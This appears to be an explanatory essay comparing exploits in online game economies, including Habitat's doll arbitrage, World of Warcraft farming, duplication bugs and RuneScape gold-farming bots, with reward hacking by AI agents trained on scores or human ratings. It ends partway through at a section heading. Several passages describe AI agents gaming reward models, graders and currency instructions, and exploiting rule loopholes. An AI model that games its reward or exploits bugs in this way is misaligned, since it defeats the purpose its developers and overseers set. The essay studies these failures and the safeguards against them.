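# What online game economies reveal about AI agents that optimise for currency and human ratings

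## Game currencies, player ratings and AI agents trained on a score

In a massively multiplayer online game, thousands of people play at once in a shared setting that continues when any of them logs off. World of Warcraft, EverQuest and EVE Online are well-known examples. The broader term "virtual world" also covers places such as Second Life, which have no quests and no way to win. Many of these worlds reward their users in two ways. The company running the world issues an in-world currency (gold, credits, ISK) for activities it wants to encourage. It may also track player approval through ratings, votes, commendations, visits or time spent, and use the results to decide whom other players see or trust.

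For about forty years, players have found ways to earn game currency and ratings without doing what the designers intended. AI developers now have a similar problem. They use a numerical score to train AI agents, programs that take actions towards a goal, and the agents often raise the score in ways nobody wanted. Game companies' records may provide evidence of which rules and safeguards keep working.

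Online game worlds go back to text-only games such as MUD1, which opened in 1978. By the time the economist Castronova surveyed the field in *On Virtual Economies* (2003), several million people had accounts. About a third of adult EverQuest players spent more hours a week in the game than in paid work.

### How money enters and leaves a game

Most game currencies have no fixed supply. A rule that creates currency is called a faucet, such as one that pays a player new money for killing a monster or finishing a mission. A rule that destroys currency is called a sink, such as a repair bill or an insurance fee. The total players hold changes by the amount the faucets create minus the amount the sinks destroy. When that total grows quickly, players can afford more than the designers planned for, and the game becomes too easy and then dull.

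Koster (2004) gave this reason in *Astromech Stats* for why the staff of Star Wars Galaxies closely watched credits entering and leaving the game. Missions supplied the vast majority of new credits in April 2004, with loot a distant second. The sinks (Koster calls them drains) were more varied and included vehicle maintenance and the upkeep of player-built cities.

The same accounts showed staff that the game was destroying more currency than it created, yet players were not running short. Staff concluded that much of the money in circulation was counterfeit and looked for a duplication bug, an error that lets a player copy money or goods. They found one, banned many people, deleted trillions of credits and let the deficit continue until it absorbed the rest. Such duplication is an exploit, which means using a bug or a gap in the rules to gain rewards the designer did not intend. Players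 also stay for less time in games where duplication has happened, according to *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?*, an essay on Koster's website.

Bookkeeping catches counterfeiting because copied money never passes through a faucet. It is much less help against someone who collects currency from a legitimate faucet all day, since that income looks like everyone else's. The evidence is mixed on whether such people cause inflation, as players often claim. Heeks (2010) notes in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* that prices in EVE Online fell between October 2005 and June 2007, although people were gathering currency there to sell. An early study of EverQuest also found falling prices.

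### Why game gold has a price in dollars

A game company can create any amount of its own currency at almost no cost, but players pay for it because the company deliberately keeps it scarce. Gold takes hours to earn, and some players have more money than time, while for others it is the reverse. In *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a World Bank study, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011) give the invented example of a 34-year-old World of Warcraft player whose job has become busier. His friends' characters have moved ahead of his, and the game is designed so that only characters of similar level can usefully play together, so he buys $100 of gold. Of that, the payment service keeps $2, a large Chinese retailer keeps $30, a small gaming workshop gets $45 after wages, and the worker who gathered the gold earns about $23.

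Gold farming is gathering game currency to sell, by hand or with software. Real-money trading is the selling, which Heeks traces back to at least 1987. Some companies run official marketplaces, but "real-money trading" here means only trade that breaks the game's rules. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that this trade was worth roughly $3.0 billion in 2009. They multiplied the number of paying players by the share who buy (about one in four) and by average spending. The spending figure is the weakest of the three because people misremember what they spent. One industry expert told them that bots, programs that play an account in place of a person, produced half of the currency on sale, manual farms produced 30 percent, and thieves took 20 percent from other players' accounts.

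Honest players suffer in several ways. Professionals can take over the best hunting grounds so completely that ordinary players rarely get a turn. Advertising fills the chat channels, account theft becomes profitable, and owning a rare sword no longer shows that a player achieved anything.

### Approval as a second kind of payment

Players can show approval by commending a teammate after a match, voting for a post, rating a trading partner or spending time in a place that someone else built. Companies use the totals to rank content and identify trustworthy people, and in some virtual worlds they also use them to decide how much to pay creators.

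The company decides how gold is created, but any account holder can create approval with a click, usually without giving anything up. The number of accounts limits the supply of approval, so a person or program can fraudulently create more of it by controlling several accounts, known as alternate accounts. Using many of them to pass for independent people is called a Sybil attack.

Real people also sell their clicks. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist describe marketing agencies that paid users small sums to "like" a brand's Facebook page, which raised the brand's ranking in searches. They group this with gold farming because in both trades customers pay to get around a scarcity that the platform created deliberately, and the platform becomes less useful to other users.

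### Training on a score and deploying with a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores. The developer sets a task, the model makes several attempts, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times, and the procedure never takes into account why an attempt scored well.

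The score used to train an AI agent can be a game's own points. Google DeepMind trained an early system this way to play 49 Atari games, according to *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026). DeepMind's later SIMA agents follow instructions in ordinary language instead of trying to get a high score. The company now plans to study agents in EVE Online, starting with an offline copy of the game.

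Training on human ratings needs an extra stage, because people cannot rate answers fast enough to keep up with the training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual method. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The main model then trains to maximise

predicted approval − β × (distance from the starting model),

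where β sets how strongly the developer discourages drift. So the main model trains against an imitation of the raters' taste, including whatever superficial features won them over. An authoritative tone is one, and tidy formatting another. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. This removes the raters' biases, but a check on the final answer cannot tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

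When a model is deployed with a goal, its training is finished and its parameters stay fixed. Its owner, the person who sets it up and directs it, writes an instruction such as "earn as much as you can" or "keep the users happy", and the model acts on it using what it already knows. For example, the task list for the game-playing test *RuneBench*, which MaxBittker published in *rs-bench*, instructs finished models to maximise their coins using any strategy. A trick that such an agent discovers may last only as long as its notes do, whereas a trick rewarded during training becomes part of the model and is present wherever the model is used.

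Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, measured how much reinforcement learning adds to prompting. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, removed the fixes, and had a language model propose strategies that would score well under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered 61 percent of the closed loopholes. Three methods that used prompts alone, with the same number of attempts, found between 43 and 54 percent. The difference was far larger in a simulation of social-media engagement, where repeated prompting peaked at a score of 720 and training reached about 25 times that. Real loopholes leave a public record, so the model may have already read about some of them, which would inflate every method's results. Even so, a model can find a good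 share of the gaps in a set of rules without this training when its instructions reward a high score.

### A proxy in numbers

A proxy is a score used to measure what a designer wants, and it can rise even when the designer gets no more of what they want. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to help new players and measures this by the agent's approval votes. The agent has ten hours to divide between helping players and swapping votes with other accounts. In an hour of helping, it assists four players and gets one vote from each. In an hour of swapping, it gets twelve votes and helps nobody.

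| Hours helping | Hours swapping votes | Approval votes | Players helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 120 | 0 |

Every hour that moves from helping to swapping adds eight votes and means four fewer players get help. A training process that rewards only votes will push the agent towards the bottom row. This is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on its reward but fails the purpose the reward was meant to serve. Wang and colleagues cite a strict definition that requires pursuing the proxy to lower performance on the real objective, and the example meets it. They also connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Votes were a fair guide to help given until the agent found another way to get them.

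On these figures, a filter that detects and cancels swapped votes must cancel more than two thirds of them before swapping earns less than honest helping, which earns four votes an hour. If the filter also cancels a quarter of the honest votes, helpers lose votes they deserved and earn only three an hour, so the filter must cancel more than three quarters of the swapped votes.

These comparisons assume that someone can see the right-hand column. A designer who looks only at votes would judge the middle row twice as good as the top one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to get a second measurement. One AI grader scores answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different families regrades the same answers. Only the panel's unanimous judgments count. Because the panel isn't used in training, a gap between the two scores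 suggests that the answers suit the first grader in particular. The panel's score is still a proxy, but a better one, and it agrees with human experts about as well as they agree with one another. The Star Wars Galaxies staff had relied on the same principle when their record of money flows disagreed with what players could evidently afford.

### Three doubts about the comparison

The claim to test is that players and AI agents both search for whatever raises their score. If so, we should expect reward rules that failed with players to fail with agents too, and safeguards that worked with players are worth trying with agents. There are three reasons for doubt.

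People play for more than the score. Castronova pointed out that players pay to have obstacles put in their way, and wrote a player's satisfaction as

S = aR − b(C − W)²,

where R is the reward, C the difficulty, W the difficulty that suits the player, and a and b are weights. An exploit raises R but may push C so low that the game is no longer worth playing, and some players will leave it alone for that reason. An agent in training has only the R term unless its developer adds something else. Game records could therefore understate how hard an agent will press on a weak rule. Gold farmers come closer to the agent's position: they work for the proceeds, and one told IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Dirty* that the work soon became tedious.

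A ban can also wipe out years of a player's progress and cut them off from friends, which is presumably why the threat of one restrains ordinary players. It restrains professionals much less. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist found that they treat the cost of new accounts as a normal business expense. A ban matters to an AI agent only if it lowers the agent's score, stops it from carrying out its instructions, or bothers its owner.

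Many exploits that look like the work of software were a person's idea. IEEE Spectrum described Richard Thurman's Ultima Online operation, in which 30 computers gathered gold automatically and made him more than $25,000 a month at his peak. His characters cooked chickens by the hundred and sold them to taverns. The program could not recognise moneymaking opportunities, so Thurman found each one himself and then wrote the code to exploit it. His case is therefore evidence about bot owners, and is little evidence of what an AI agent would do unprompted. AI agents can now do some of the programming themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agents wrote 2,783 programs along the way. Any analysis of a recent case therefore needs to establish whether the owner or the model found the opportunity.

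### Five questions for each case

The cases come from very different games and several decades, so comparing them means asking the same things of each:

1. What did the company or developer reward?
2. How did players or agents get the reward without the intended behaviour?
3. What did the company or the community do about it?
4. Did that work?
5. What did the exploit, and the response to it, cost honest players?

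The hardest thing to establish is often whether a measure worked. Sony, for instance, told IEEE Spectrum that over several years it had removed more than 20,000 players suspected of farming gold in its games. That figure does not show how many of those players came back under new accounts, how many were innocent, or whether less farmed gold was for sale afterwards.

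## Habitat and World of Warcraft Forever: profit from gaps in the rules

Habitat was one of the earliest virtual worlds with pictures. Lucasfilm Games built it for QuantumLink, an online service for the Commodore 64 home computer, and a few hundred people tried it out in 1987 and 1988. They steered cartoon figures called Avatars around towns and wilderness, where they could chat, run businesses and hunt for treasure. A new Avatar had 2,000 tokens, the game's currency, in the bank and received another 100 on each day its player logged in.

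In Habitat, vending machines sold goods for tokens, and pawn machines bought them back and were meant to pay less than the sale price. The game's designers, Morningstar and Farmer (1990), explain in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* that they gave each vending machine its own prices to make the economy more interesting, but accidentally set two prices too low. One machine sold dolls for 75 tokens when a pawn machine would pay 100. Another, across town, sold crystal balls for 18,000 tokens when a pawn machine would pay 30,000.

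A few players noticed that they could pawn dolls for more than they paid for them. They spent all their money on dolls, carried them across town, pawned them and went back for more. After hours of this they could afford a crystal ball, and they began doing the same with crystal balls. *Habitat Anecdotes* (Farmer, 1988) reports that at least three people finished with between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens.

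### From 2,000 tokens to 100,000 in twelve rounds

Suppose a player has only the opening 2,000 tokens, spends as much as possible in every round and can carry any number of goods.

| Round | Goods bought | Tokens after pawning them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 dolls | 2,650 |
| 2 | 35 dolls | 3,525 |
| 3 | 47 dolls | 4,700 |
| 4 | 62 dolls | 6,250 |
| 5 | 83 dolls | 8,325 |
| 6 | 111 dolls | 11,100 |
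| 7 | 148 dolls | 14,800 |
| 8 | 197 dolls | 19,725 |
| 9 | 1 crystal ball | 31,725 |
| 10 | 1 crystal ball | 43,725 |
| 11 | 2 crystal balls | 67,725 |
| 12 | 3 crystal balls | 103,725 |

Three more rounds would bring the total to about 452,000, near the top of Farmer's range. The money grows this fast because each doll sells for a third more than it cost, and each crystal ball for two thirds more.

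Real players couldn't carry 197 dolls at once, and Farmer mentions that they bought boxes to hold more. A carrying limit caps the profit on each trip. A player who starts with 2,000 tokens and earns 25 on each doll must carry 640 dolls across town to afford a crystal ball. After that, trading seven crystal balls brings the player's total past 100,000 tokens. Each one earns 12,000 tokens, as much as 120 days of login bonuses.

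None of these trades looked wrong by itself. The player bought and pawned each doll at the posted price, and both machines worked as the designers had set them. The vending machine was a sink that destroyed 75 tokens, and the pawn machine was a faucet that created 100. The extra 25 tokens showed up only when someone looked at the two transactions together, so a search for failed payments or incorrect charges would have found nothing. Comparing the price lists beforehand would have revealed the problem, because no pawn machine should pay more for an item than the cheapest vending machine charges.

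The designers found out from a daily database report, which showed that the money supply was five times what it had been the day before. They suspected a software fault and were puzzled that nobody had reported one. They wrote to the two richest players to ask where the money came from. The players said they had got it "fair and square" and would not say how. They gave in after some pleading, and the designers corrected the prices.

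Neither account mentions taking any tokens back. The newly rich players spent much of their money on popular treasure hunts for everyone else. Farmer at first thought they had cheated. The man who planned the scheme later ran for sheriff of Habitat's main town and won by a landslide, even though Farmer had asked at the public debate how he got his campaign money.

This ended well in large part because most active players already had plenty of tokens and there was little of importance to buy. The main exception was rare heads for Avatars, which rose steeply in value as the wealth spread.

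### The Blackmaw Hold farm

Scarcity mattered much more in World of Warcraft: Forever, an online role-playing game that Blizzard released in early November 2026. Blizzard kept gold scarce in the opening weeks, for example by cutting the prices shops pay for some crafted goods. Then players began reaching the top level and found Blackmaw Hold.

In the game's dungeons, tough "elite" monsters carry better loot than weaker ones. In Blackmaw Hold, a large group of weak monsters dropped elite loot. Output Lag's *WoW* (2026), a news report from the day of the fix, quotes a player who compared 50 silver a kill there with 5 silver in another dungeon. A well-equipped mage could ride past the entrance area, gather a crowd of these monsters, kill them all with one spell and reset the dungeon. One player's log showed about 25 resets in seven hours.

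Players claimed to earn 160 gold an hour. One gold is worth 100 silver, so at 50 silver per kill they would have needed 320 kills an hour. At the usual 5 silver per kill, the same kills would have earned 16 gold.

Members of top guilds had reportedly known about the farm for days and kept quiet. On 16 November a player posted a video of the method, and within hours Blizzard stopped the monsters from dropping anything. By the next day it had also locked the accounts of a couple of hundred players. Kicevski (2026), in *Blizzard Locks World of Warcraft*, says these "economy locks" were meant to limit the effect on other players while the company worked out what each account had gained. Blizzard then began deleting the gold, including what players had made by selling the loot to shops, and suspended the heaviest users. The first suspensions players reported lasted one to three days.

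GamesRadar+'s *WoW Forever economy takes a hit as players go big* quotes other players who had demanded more, including one who threatened to quit unless the gold was removed and several who wanted permanent bans. They worried about prices. Someone with thousands of gold can buy every listing of a scarce crafting material and relist it at a higher price, which players who earned their money slowly then have to pay.

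### Where efficient play ends

Blizzard does not object to players finding efficient farming spots. This "has always been part of the game", according to its statement in GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft*, and most players have paid for their best mounts that way since 2004. The Blackmaw farmers used ordinary spells on monsters that anyone of their level could fight, so Blizzard needed another reason to punish them.

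According to the announcement, quoted in Output Lag's second *WoW* article (2026), people who ran the dungeon a few times and happened to gain from the loot "did nothing wrong". The penalties were for those who recognised the loot as a mistake and spent a long time farming that one group of monsters.

A company cannot see what a player recognised, so it has to judge from conduct. One well-known streamer argued that the farm was overpowered but not bugged, because similar monsters elsewhere in the game dropped the same things. But he had told his viewers that he meant to abuse the farm before Blizzard weakened it. This undercuts his defence, because a player who expects a company to close a source of income as soon as it finds out has a fair idea of what the company wants. The Habitat traders gave a similar sign when they refused to explain their fortunes. Secrecy is imperfect evidence, however,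 since players also hide legitimate hunting grounds from competitors.

A ban on tampering with the software would draw a much clearer line, but it would not have covered the doll traders or the Blackmaw farmers, who could claim to be playing the game as supplied. Habitat players who rewrote their copies of the program could hardly claim that. Habitat's designers had a rule that the central computer should never trust data from a player's computer, but they made exceptions for a few features where they thought cheating would do no harm. Players changed the program to cheat in exactly those places.

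The size of the reward does not reliably separate skill from abuse either. Output Lag reports that a slower version of the farm, in a different dungeon, paid about 60 gold an hour. Good players are supposed to earn more than less skilled ones, and it is hard to name a figure between 60 and 160 gold an hour at which skill becomes abuse.

That leaves the designers' intentions, which players can only guess at. In Habitat this was harder than it looks, because the designers wanted prices to differ from shop to shop and wanted players to notice. Buying cheaply in one place and selling at a profit in another was close to what they intended, and Morningstar and Farmer accept that the traders thought the bug was a deliberate feature. The traders still had some reason for suspicion, since a designer is unlikely to have wanted a machine that pays more than the shop price for unlimited quantities of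 the same doll.

Blizzard's standard gives sensible results at the extremes. Someone who clears the dungeon twice with friends is innocent, while someone who farms one group of monsters for fifty hours, as one player reportedly did, is guilty. Most of the hard cases are players who stayed for an evening and half suspected that something was wrong.

### An agent told only to earn as much as possible

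None of these distinctions affects the choice of an AI agent told only to maximise its currency. Of the ways it knows to earn tokens, logging in pays 100 a day, a treasure hunt may pay a few thousand, and the doll and crystal ball trades pay more than either, so it trades. A capable language model might well work out that a pawn price above the shop price is a mistake, but its instruction gives it no reason to act on that conclusion. Training on the same score produces the same behaviour even if the model never considers whether the price is a mistake, as long as some of its attempts include the doll trade by chance.

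Agents also lack some of the limits that slowed Habitat's players. Most testers paid 8 cents a minute, or $4.80 an hour, to be connected, and Farmer associates the scheme with people who had free accounts and could stay on for hours. Players could also get bored of carrying dolls back and forth. An agent will not stop out of boredom, though its owner may have to pay for its running time.

Blizzard's standard is difficult to apply to software. A human player who spends fifty hours fighting the same monsters probably knows that something is unusual about them. An agent will stay at the best-paying spot for as long as it pays best, whether the cause is a bug or a clever route that the designers would admire, so we can't tell from the length of its stay what it recognised.

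An owner who cares about the difference has to state it in the instruction. For example, the owner could tell the agent to earn as much as possible by methods the company would leave in place if it knew about them, and to report anything that looks like a mistake. The agent will sometimes guess wrongly about the company's wishes, but it will at least be considering whether the company would allow the method, a question that would have distinguished the doll trade from ordinary bargain hunting.

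Reporting could also earn a reward. Suppose an exploit is worth G tokens and the company has a probability p of discovering it and taking everything back. Keeping quiet is worth (1 − p) × G on average, so the reward for reporting has to be larger than that. If a Habitat trader could make 100,000 tokens with no risk of losing them, the reward would have to exceed 100,000. If the company recovered the money nine times out of ten, a reward above 10,000 would be enough. Farmer was angry that nobody had filed a bug report, but a player who filed one would have given up a large profit and received nothing in return.

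### Taking the money back

Gains can be reversed only if records connect them to particular accounts and the money is still there. Blizzard seems to have had good records, since it could distinguish a couple of hundred persistent farmers from everyone else who had been through the dungeon, and it followed at least some of the transfers. A player who reported four suspensions in their guild said an alternate account that had received items by mail was also barred from the Auction House, the game's central market.

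It is less certain that the gold was still in the account. Players circulated a screenshot in which the same streamer had set up a purchase of all 238 Arcane Crystals on the Auction House for 1,854 gold. If a purchase like that goes through, the gold goes to sellers who did nothing wrong, and the farmer holds every crystal on the market. Deleting the farmer's remaining gold would not remove the crystals, so the company would have to take those as well or charge the account for gold it no longer has.

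Players had used the farm for days before the fix, which gave them time to spend the gold. Blizzard acted within hours of the video, which suggests that publicity prompted the repair. A daily total like Habitat's might not have helped. Some players thought that a few thousand gold spread across scattered characters was "a drop in a lake" in a game of this size, and if they are right, the total would hardly have changed. In a large economy, the company has to track income by account or payouts by type of monster.

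Quick fixes can also hurt players who weren't exploiting anything. Blizzard's fix removed all loot from the Blackmaw monsters, so groups that played the dungeon normally lost it too. In Habitat, a dungeon shop charged 1,000 tokens for magic wands that teleported other Avatars away, and thieves used them to separate people from their belongings. Farmer limited the number of times a wand would work, which outraged many players, including some who had used the wands to rescue people who were lost. Fast action against accounts also sometimes hits the wrong people. Blizzard had warned of false positives in its separate campaign against suspected gold buyers, according to GamesRadar+'s *World of Warcraft*.

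People resist giving back what they believe they won. Habitat's staff sometimes played a villain called DEATH, who carried a gun that killed with one shot. Twice the character died and a player picked up the gun. The first time, a member of staff threatened to close the player's account. The player handed the gun over, but he and his friends were upset because he had taken it in the normal course of the game. The second time, the staff stayed in character and bought the gun back for 10,000 tokens in front of a crowd, which satisfied everyone. Buying an item back suits a single object held by an honest player, but paying people to return gold they gained through an exploit would give them a second profit.

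The Blackmaw penalties have not stopped players from looking for gaps. Later in November, some exploited a battleground, Alterac Valley, to raise their reputation, which is a character's standing with the game's factions. GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard steps in as World of Warcraft* reports that Blizzard intervened again and that some players thought it had waited too long.

### When copied money has already spread

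A company has less time to respond to a duplication bug than to a monster that drops too much money. The Blackmaw farmers had to kill for every coin, but someone who can copy money may be able to produce a fortune in minutes. EHG, the company behind the online role-playing game Last Epoch, had to deal with such a bug over a weekend. Players reported that others were copying gold through direct trades between accounts. EHG switched off those trades from its servers, increased its monitoring and began acting against the people responsible. It announced that prices on the Bazaar, the game's market, were stabilising.

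Players who replied to the announcement said that the company had acted too late. One had sold rings for 40 million gold each, now saw them listed for 150 to 200 million, and said that good items cost three to five times as much as before. These are individual complaints, not a price index, but they do not contradict EHG, because prices can stay high after they stop rising.

By then, honest sellers had accepted the copied gold as payment for their goods. Players with nothing to sell had the same savings but faced higher prices. Banning the players who copied the gold removes only what they haven't spent, and coins carry no mark showing whether they were copied.

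The company could instead roll the game back to a version saved before the bug. That would remove all the copied gold, along with everything else that has happened since. If 10,000 people have each played for ten hours over a weekend, a rollback erases 100,000 hours of play. One of the players pointed out that this loss grows with every hour the company waits. Another thought that doing nothing might be the least bad choice, because some people would leave whatever EHG did. The Star Wars Galaxies staff had dealt with copied credits more slowly, by deleting those they could identify and letting the game's sinks absorb the rest.

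Developers face a version of the rollback problem when an AI agent finds an exploit during training. Deleting the agent's gold corrects the game's accounts, but it doesn't undo any training that has already adjusted the model towards the behaviour that earned the gold. If the developer notices before the model is adjusted, discarding the score is enough. After that, the developer may have to return to a copy of the model saved before the exploit began, and lose any useful skills the model has learned since.

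## RuneScape and World of Warcraft: bots that farm gold for sale

Gold farmers don't need a designer's mistake, as the doll traders and the Blackmaw farmers did. Their bots kill monsters or catch fish for the ordinary reward, but for far more hours than a person would, and the farmers sell the gold to other players for real money. RuneScape, an online role-playing game run by the British company Jagex, has an unusually useful record of attempts to stop this. Jagex drastically limited trade for three years and then lifted the limit, so we can see what happened to the bots after each change.

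### From a new account to a paying customer

A farmer needs many accounts because the game company will ban some of them. In RuneScape these accounts could be free. Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, wrote in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* that the vast majority of gold farming happened in the free version of the game, where people could create disposable accounts. Some farmers steal accounts from other players or pay for new ones with stolen credit cards.

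A bot plays each account, gathering gold or goods that sell for gold, and passes the takings to the seller. The seller and a customer agree a price on an outside website, then meet in the game for the handover. Bird & Bird's *R v Lakeman* describes this trade in Old School RuneScape, a separate version of RuneScape based on the 2007 game. The character who delivers the gold is often not the one who arranged the sale, which Icy Veins' *Blizzard Cracks Down on Gold Buying* lists as a common sign of a gold seller.

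Gold farmers can replace their accounts and change what their bots gather, but they still have to deliver the gold to the customer. The customer pays outside the game, so inside it one character gives another a large amount of gold and gets nothing back.

### What makes a farm profitable

An account makes money for its owner if

gold per hour × share delivered × price × hours before the ban > account cost + (computing cost per hour × hours before the ban).

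According to Esports Legal News's coverage of a recent English court case about stolen Old School RuneScape gold, illicit sellers charged about £2.70 for 13 million gold pieces, or 21 pence per million. Suppose the farmer gets 15 pence of that after the reseller's cut. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a bot gathers a million gold an hour and lasts 50 hours, a usable account costs £1, and computing costs 3 pence an hour. The account then brings in £7.50 and costs £2.50, for a profit of £5. It covers its costs after a little over eight hours.

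Each safeguard changes a different term:

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Example | Result per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | £5.00 profit |
| Faster detection | Hours before the ban | 50 hours to 8 | £0.04 loss |
| Paid membership before an account can send gold | Account cost | £1 to £7 | £1.00 loss |
| A limit on gifts | Share delivered | All to a tenth | £1.75 loss |
| Freezing suspicious gold | Share delivered | All to half | £1.25 profit |
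| Lower pay for the work bots do | Gold per hour | 1 million to 500,000 | £1.25 profit |
| Official gold sales, or penalties for buyers | Price | 15p to 10p per million | £2.50 profit |

The ranking depends on the invented figures, but some differences between the safeguards do not. Lower pay for gathering hurts honest gatherers as much as bots, while a penalty for buying gold affects only buyers, provided the company identifies them correctly. Safeguards that reduce the supply of gold also lose some of their effect, because scarcer gold sells for more and the higher price attracts farmers back.

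Old School RuneScape also taxes sales on the Grand Exchange, its central market. The tax is a sink, so it helps against inflation, but it does little against farming. At a rate of 2 percent, which honest sellers also pay, a bot that sold all its goods there would bring in £7.35 instead of £7.50, and a bot that collected coins directly would pay nothing.

The computing cost matters most for AI agents. If a language model chose every action, it might well cost more than the 15 pence an hour that the account earns, and the farm would lose money however long the account survived. But the owner could have the model write a script once and run it for 3 pence an hour.

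### RuneScape limits gifts

In December 2007, Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* announced that players would no longer be able to make "unbalanced" trades. The values of the goods on each side had to be within 3,000 coins of each other, and nobody could gain or lose more than 3,000 coins in 15 minutes. Jagex applied the rule to most new accounts immediately, because gold sellers were using them to replace banned ones. Everyone else had until the first week of January to return borrowed items and give Christmas presents.

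At that rate, a customer who bought a million coins would need more than 83 hours to receive them. Using several sending accounts would not have sped up delivery, because the limit also covered what the customer could gain. When the full rule took effect, Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* raised the limit to as much as 30,000 coins for subscribers who had completed many quests. Even at 30,000, a million coins would take more than eight hours to deliver. The lower of the two traders' limits applied, so an experienced customer receiving coins from a new account was held to that account's lower limit.

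A seller can also give a customer gold by deliberately losing a bet, dropping the gold on the ground or letting the customer kill the character carrying it. Jagex therefore changed the betting rules, hid valuable dropped items from other players and put a dead character's belongings in a grave that only their owner could open. Graves would have ruined the Wilderness, where players fought and took one another's possessions. Jagex's *Wilderness Changes, Bounty Hunter and Clan Wars!* points out that the winners would have got no loot. So Jagex moved open combat out of the Wilderness and into separate games with their own rules.

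Game designers were debating this idea at about the same time. A blogger called Tobold argued that a game could keep trading and still get rid of gold selling, as long as nobody could hand over a large sum for nothing in return. In *Digging more into RMT*, Koster questioned whether a designer could remove such lopsided exchanges. Koster also objected, in *Does trading suck?*, that players helping each other is the whole reason to make this kind of multiplayer game. RuneScape's experience supports Tobold's claim about gold selling and Koster's concern that stopping it this way makes it harder for players to help each other.

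A year later, RuneScape's creator, Andrew Gower, told players in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that real-money trading was "MASSIVELY reduced", and that bots and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had seen. He said he would make the same decision again, though he regretted how long players had waited for the new combat servers. He thought that without the change, fines from card companies and the loss of players could have bankrupted Jagex.

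Honest players could no longer give a friend a large present, bet heavily on a duel or hunt other players for loot in the Wilderness. On 10 December a clan leader organised a protest in the city of Falador, and the Wilderness Guardians Wiki's *Save The Wilderness Rally* describes the damage to player-combat clans as massive. Jagex offered replacements, such as systems for helping others train and for sharing monsters' loot, but Gower admitted that the duel tournaments weren't working well. He also said that a huge share of the year's development work had gone into new combat games.

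The effect on subscriptions is less clear. Jagex's *A Word About Our Updates* told players that the company would "certainly not be gaining money or members" from the change. Gower denied that Jagex had sacrificed good customers by driving out the farmers, because many of the farmers had paid with stolen cards. Neither statement gives the number of honest subscribers who left.

The rule also relied on Jagex's own list of prices. If players valued an item above its listed price, they made up the difference with junk that had a listed value but no real use. Gower was happy with this and did not think it helped gold sellers. Still, the listed price was a proxy for an item's worth, so a trade could pass the test while one side got a much better deal.

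### The vote that brought the bots back

In December 2010 Jagex asked players to sign a petition for the return of free trade and the old Wilderness. Gerhard reported in *Wilderness and Free Trade Referendum* that it received 1.2 million votes in less than a day. Players could not vote against the change in the petition, but they could in the referendum that followed. The RuneScape Wiki reports that 91 percent voted in favour, 7 percent voted against and 2 percent were indifferent, and Jagex's *RuneScape Referendum* confirms the majority. Gold sellers stood to gain from a yes vote and had plenty of accounts to vote with, but the margin was so wide that they probably did not decide the result.

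Jagex restored both features on 1 February 2011. Caoili (2011) had reported in January that the company believed it could now detect cheating quickly. Within months, Jagex conceded in its *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that "the war is not going in our favour". It had expected "inevitable botting" after the vote and had prepared for it, but was struggling to keep up with firms that worked on bots around the clock.

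The limits probably did suppress gold selling, because gold farming fell when Jagex introduced them and grew again after it removed them. That reversal is better evidence than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, but there was no version of RuneScape without the changes to compare against, bot software may have improved in the meantime, and both assessments come from Jagex. The company had an obvious interest in calling its unpopular rule a success, but it had no such motive in 2011 when it admitted that it was losing.

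Players voted to remove the limits anyway. Many may have thought the limits did more harm than the bots. Others may have trusted Jagex's promise to deal with the bots another way.

Jagex later brought back a much narrower limit. New free accounts could give away no more than 25,000 coins a day until they bought a membership, but they could receive any amount, so an experienced friend could still help a beginner. Existing accounts were exempt. Gerhard predicted that this would make disposable accounts a hundred times less effective for farming. The new limit has an advantage over the 2008 rule because it restricts only accounts that are easy to replace.

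Blizzard tried something similar in 2024 in two versions of World of Warcraft. Blizzard's *SOD Account Restrictions* explains that new accounts could receive gold but not send any until they had bought and used a month of game time. Blizzard did not announce the change at first, to avoid alerting the people it was aimed at, so new players who ran into the restriction had to guess why they could not send gold.

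### The mass ban of October 2011

Jagex had promised a "bot-nuking day" in *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, and on 25 October 2011 it changed RuneScape's program so that a common type of bot stopped working. The company banned about 1.5 million accounts. Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) reports that 1.35 million of these were free accounts and 150,000 were paying accounts, whose subscriptions had been worth $750,000 a month.

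At the time, people were creating 100,000 to 200,000 bot accounts a day, according to PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*, so they could have replaced all the banned accounts in about one to two weeks. The change to the program mattered more, since a new account was useless without a working bot. Jagex estimated that it had disabled 98 percent of bots. In a later statement quoted in Patent Arcade's *Jagex Wins Court Case Against Bot Developers*, it said that no bot developer had published a working update. Gerhard warned in the same statement that the contest was an arms race with "no permanent triumph".

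Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week* lists 7.7 million bans over seven days. The one-day figure of 1.5 million is better supported, because Jagex presented it at its own convention for players.

Engadget also reports that player activity fell by 60 percent. If Jagex had judged its staff by how much time people spent in RuneScape, a successful clean-up would have looked like a failure. A company that measures player approval by activity has to exclude bots from the count, or it will have a reason to tolerate them.

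According to the RuneScape Wiki, a fault in Botwatch, Jagex's new automated bot-detection system, permanently banned thousands of innocent players on 27 September 2012, with no right of appeal.

### Why ban totals are hard to interpret

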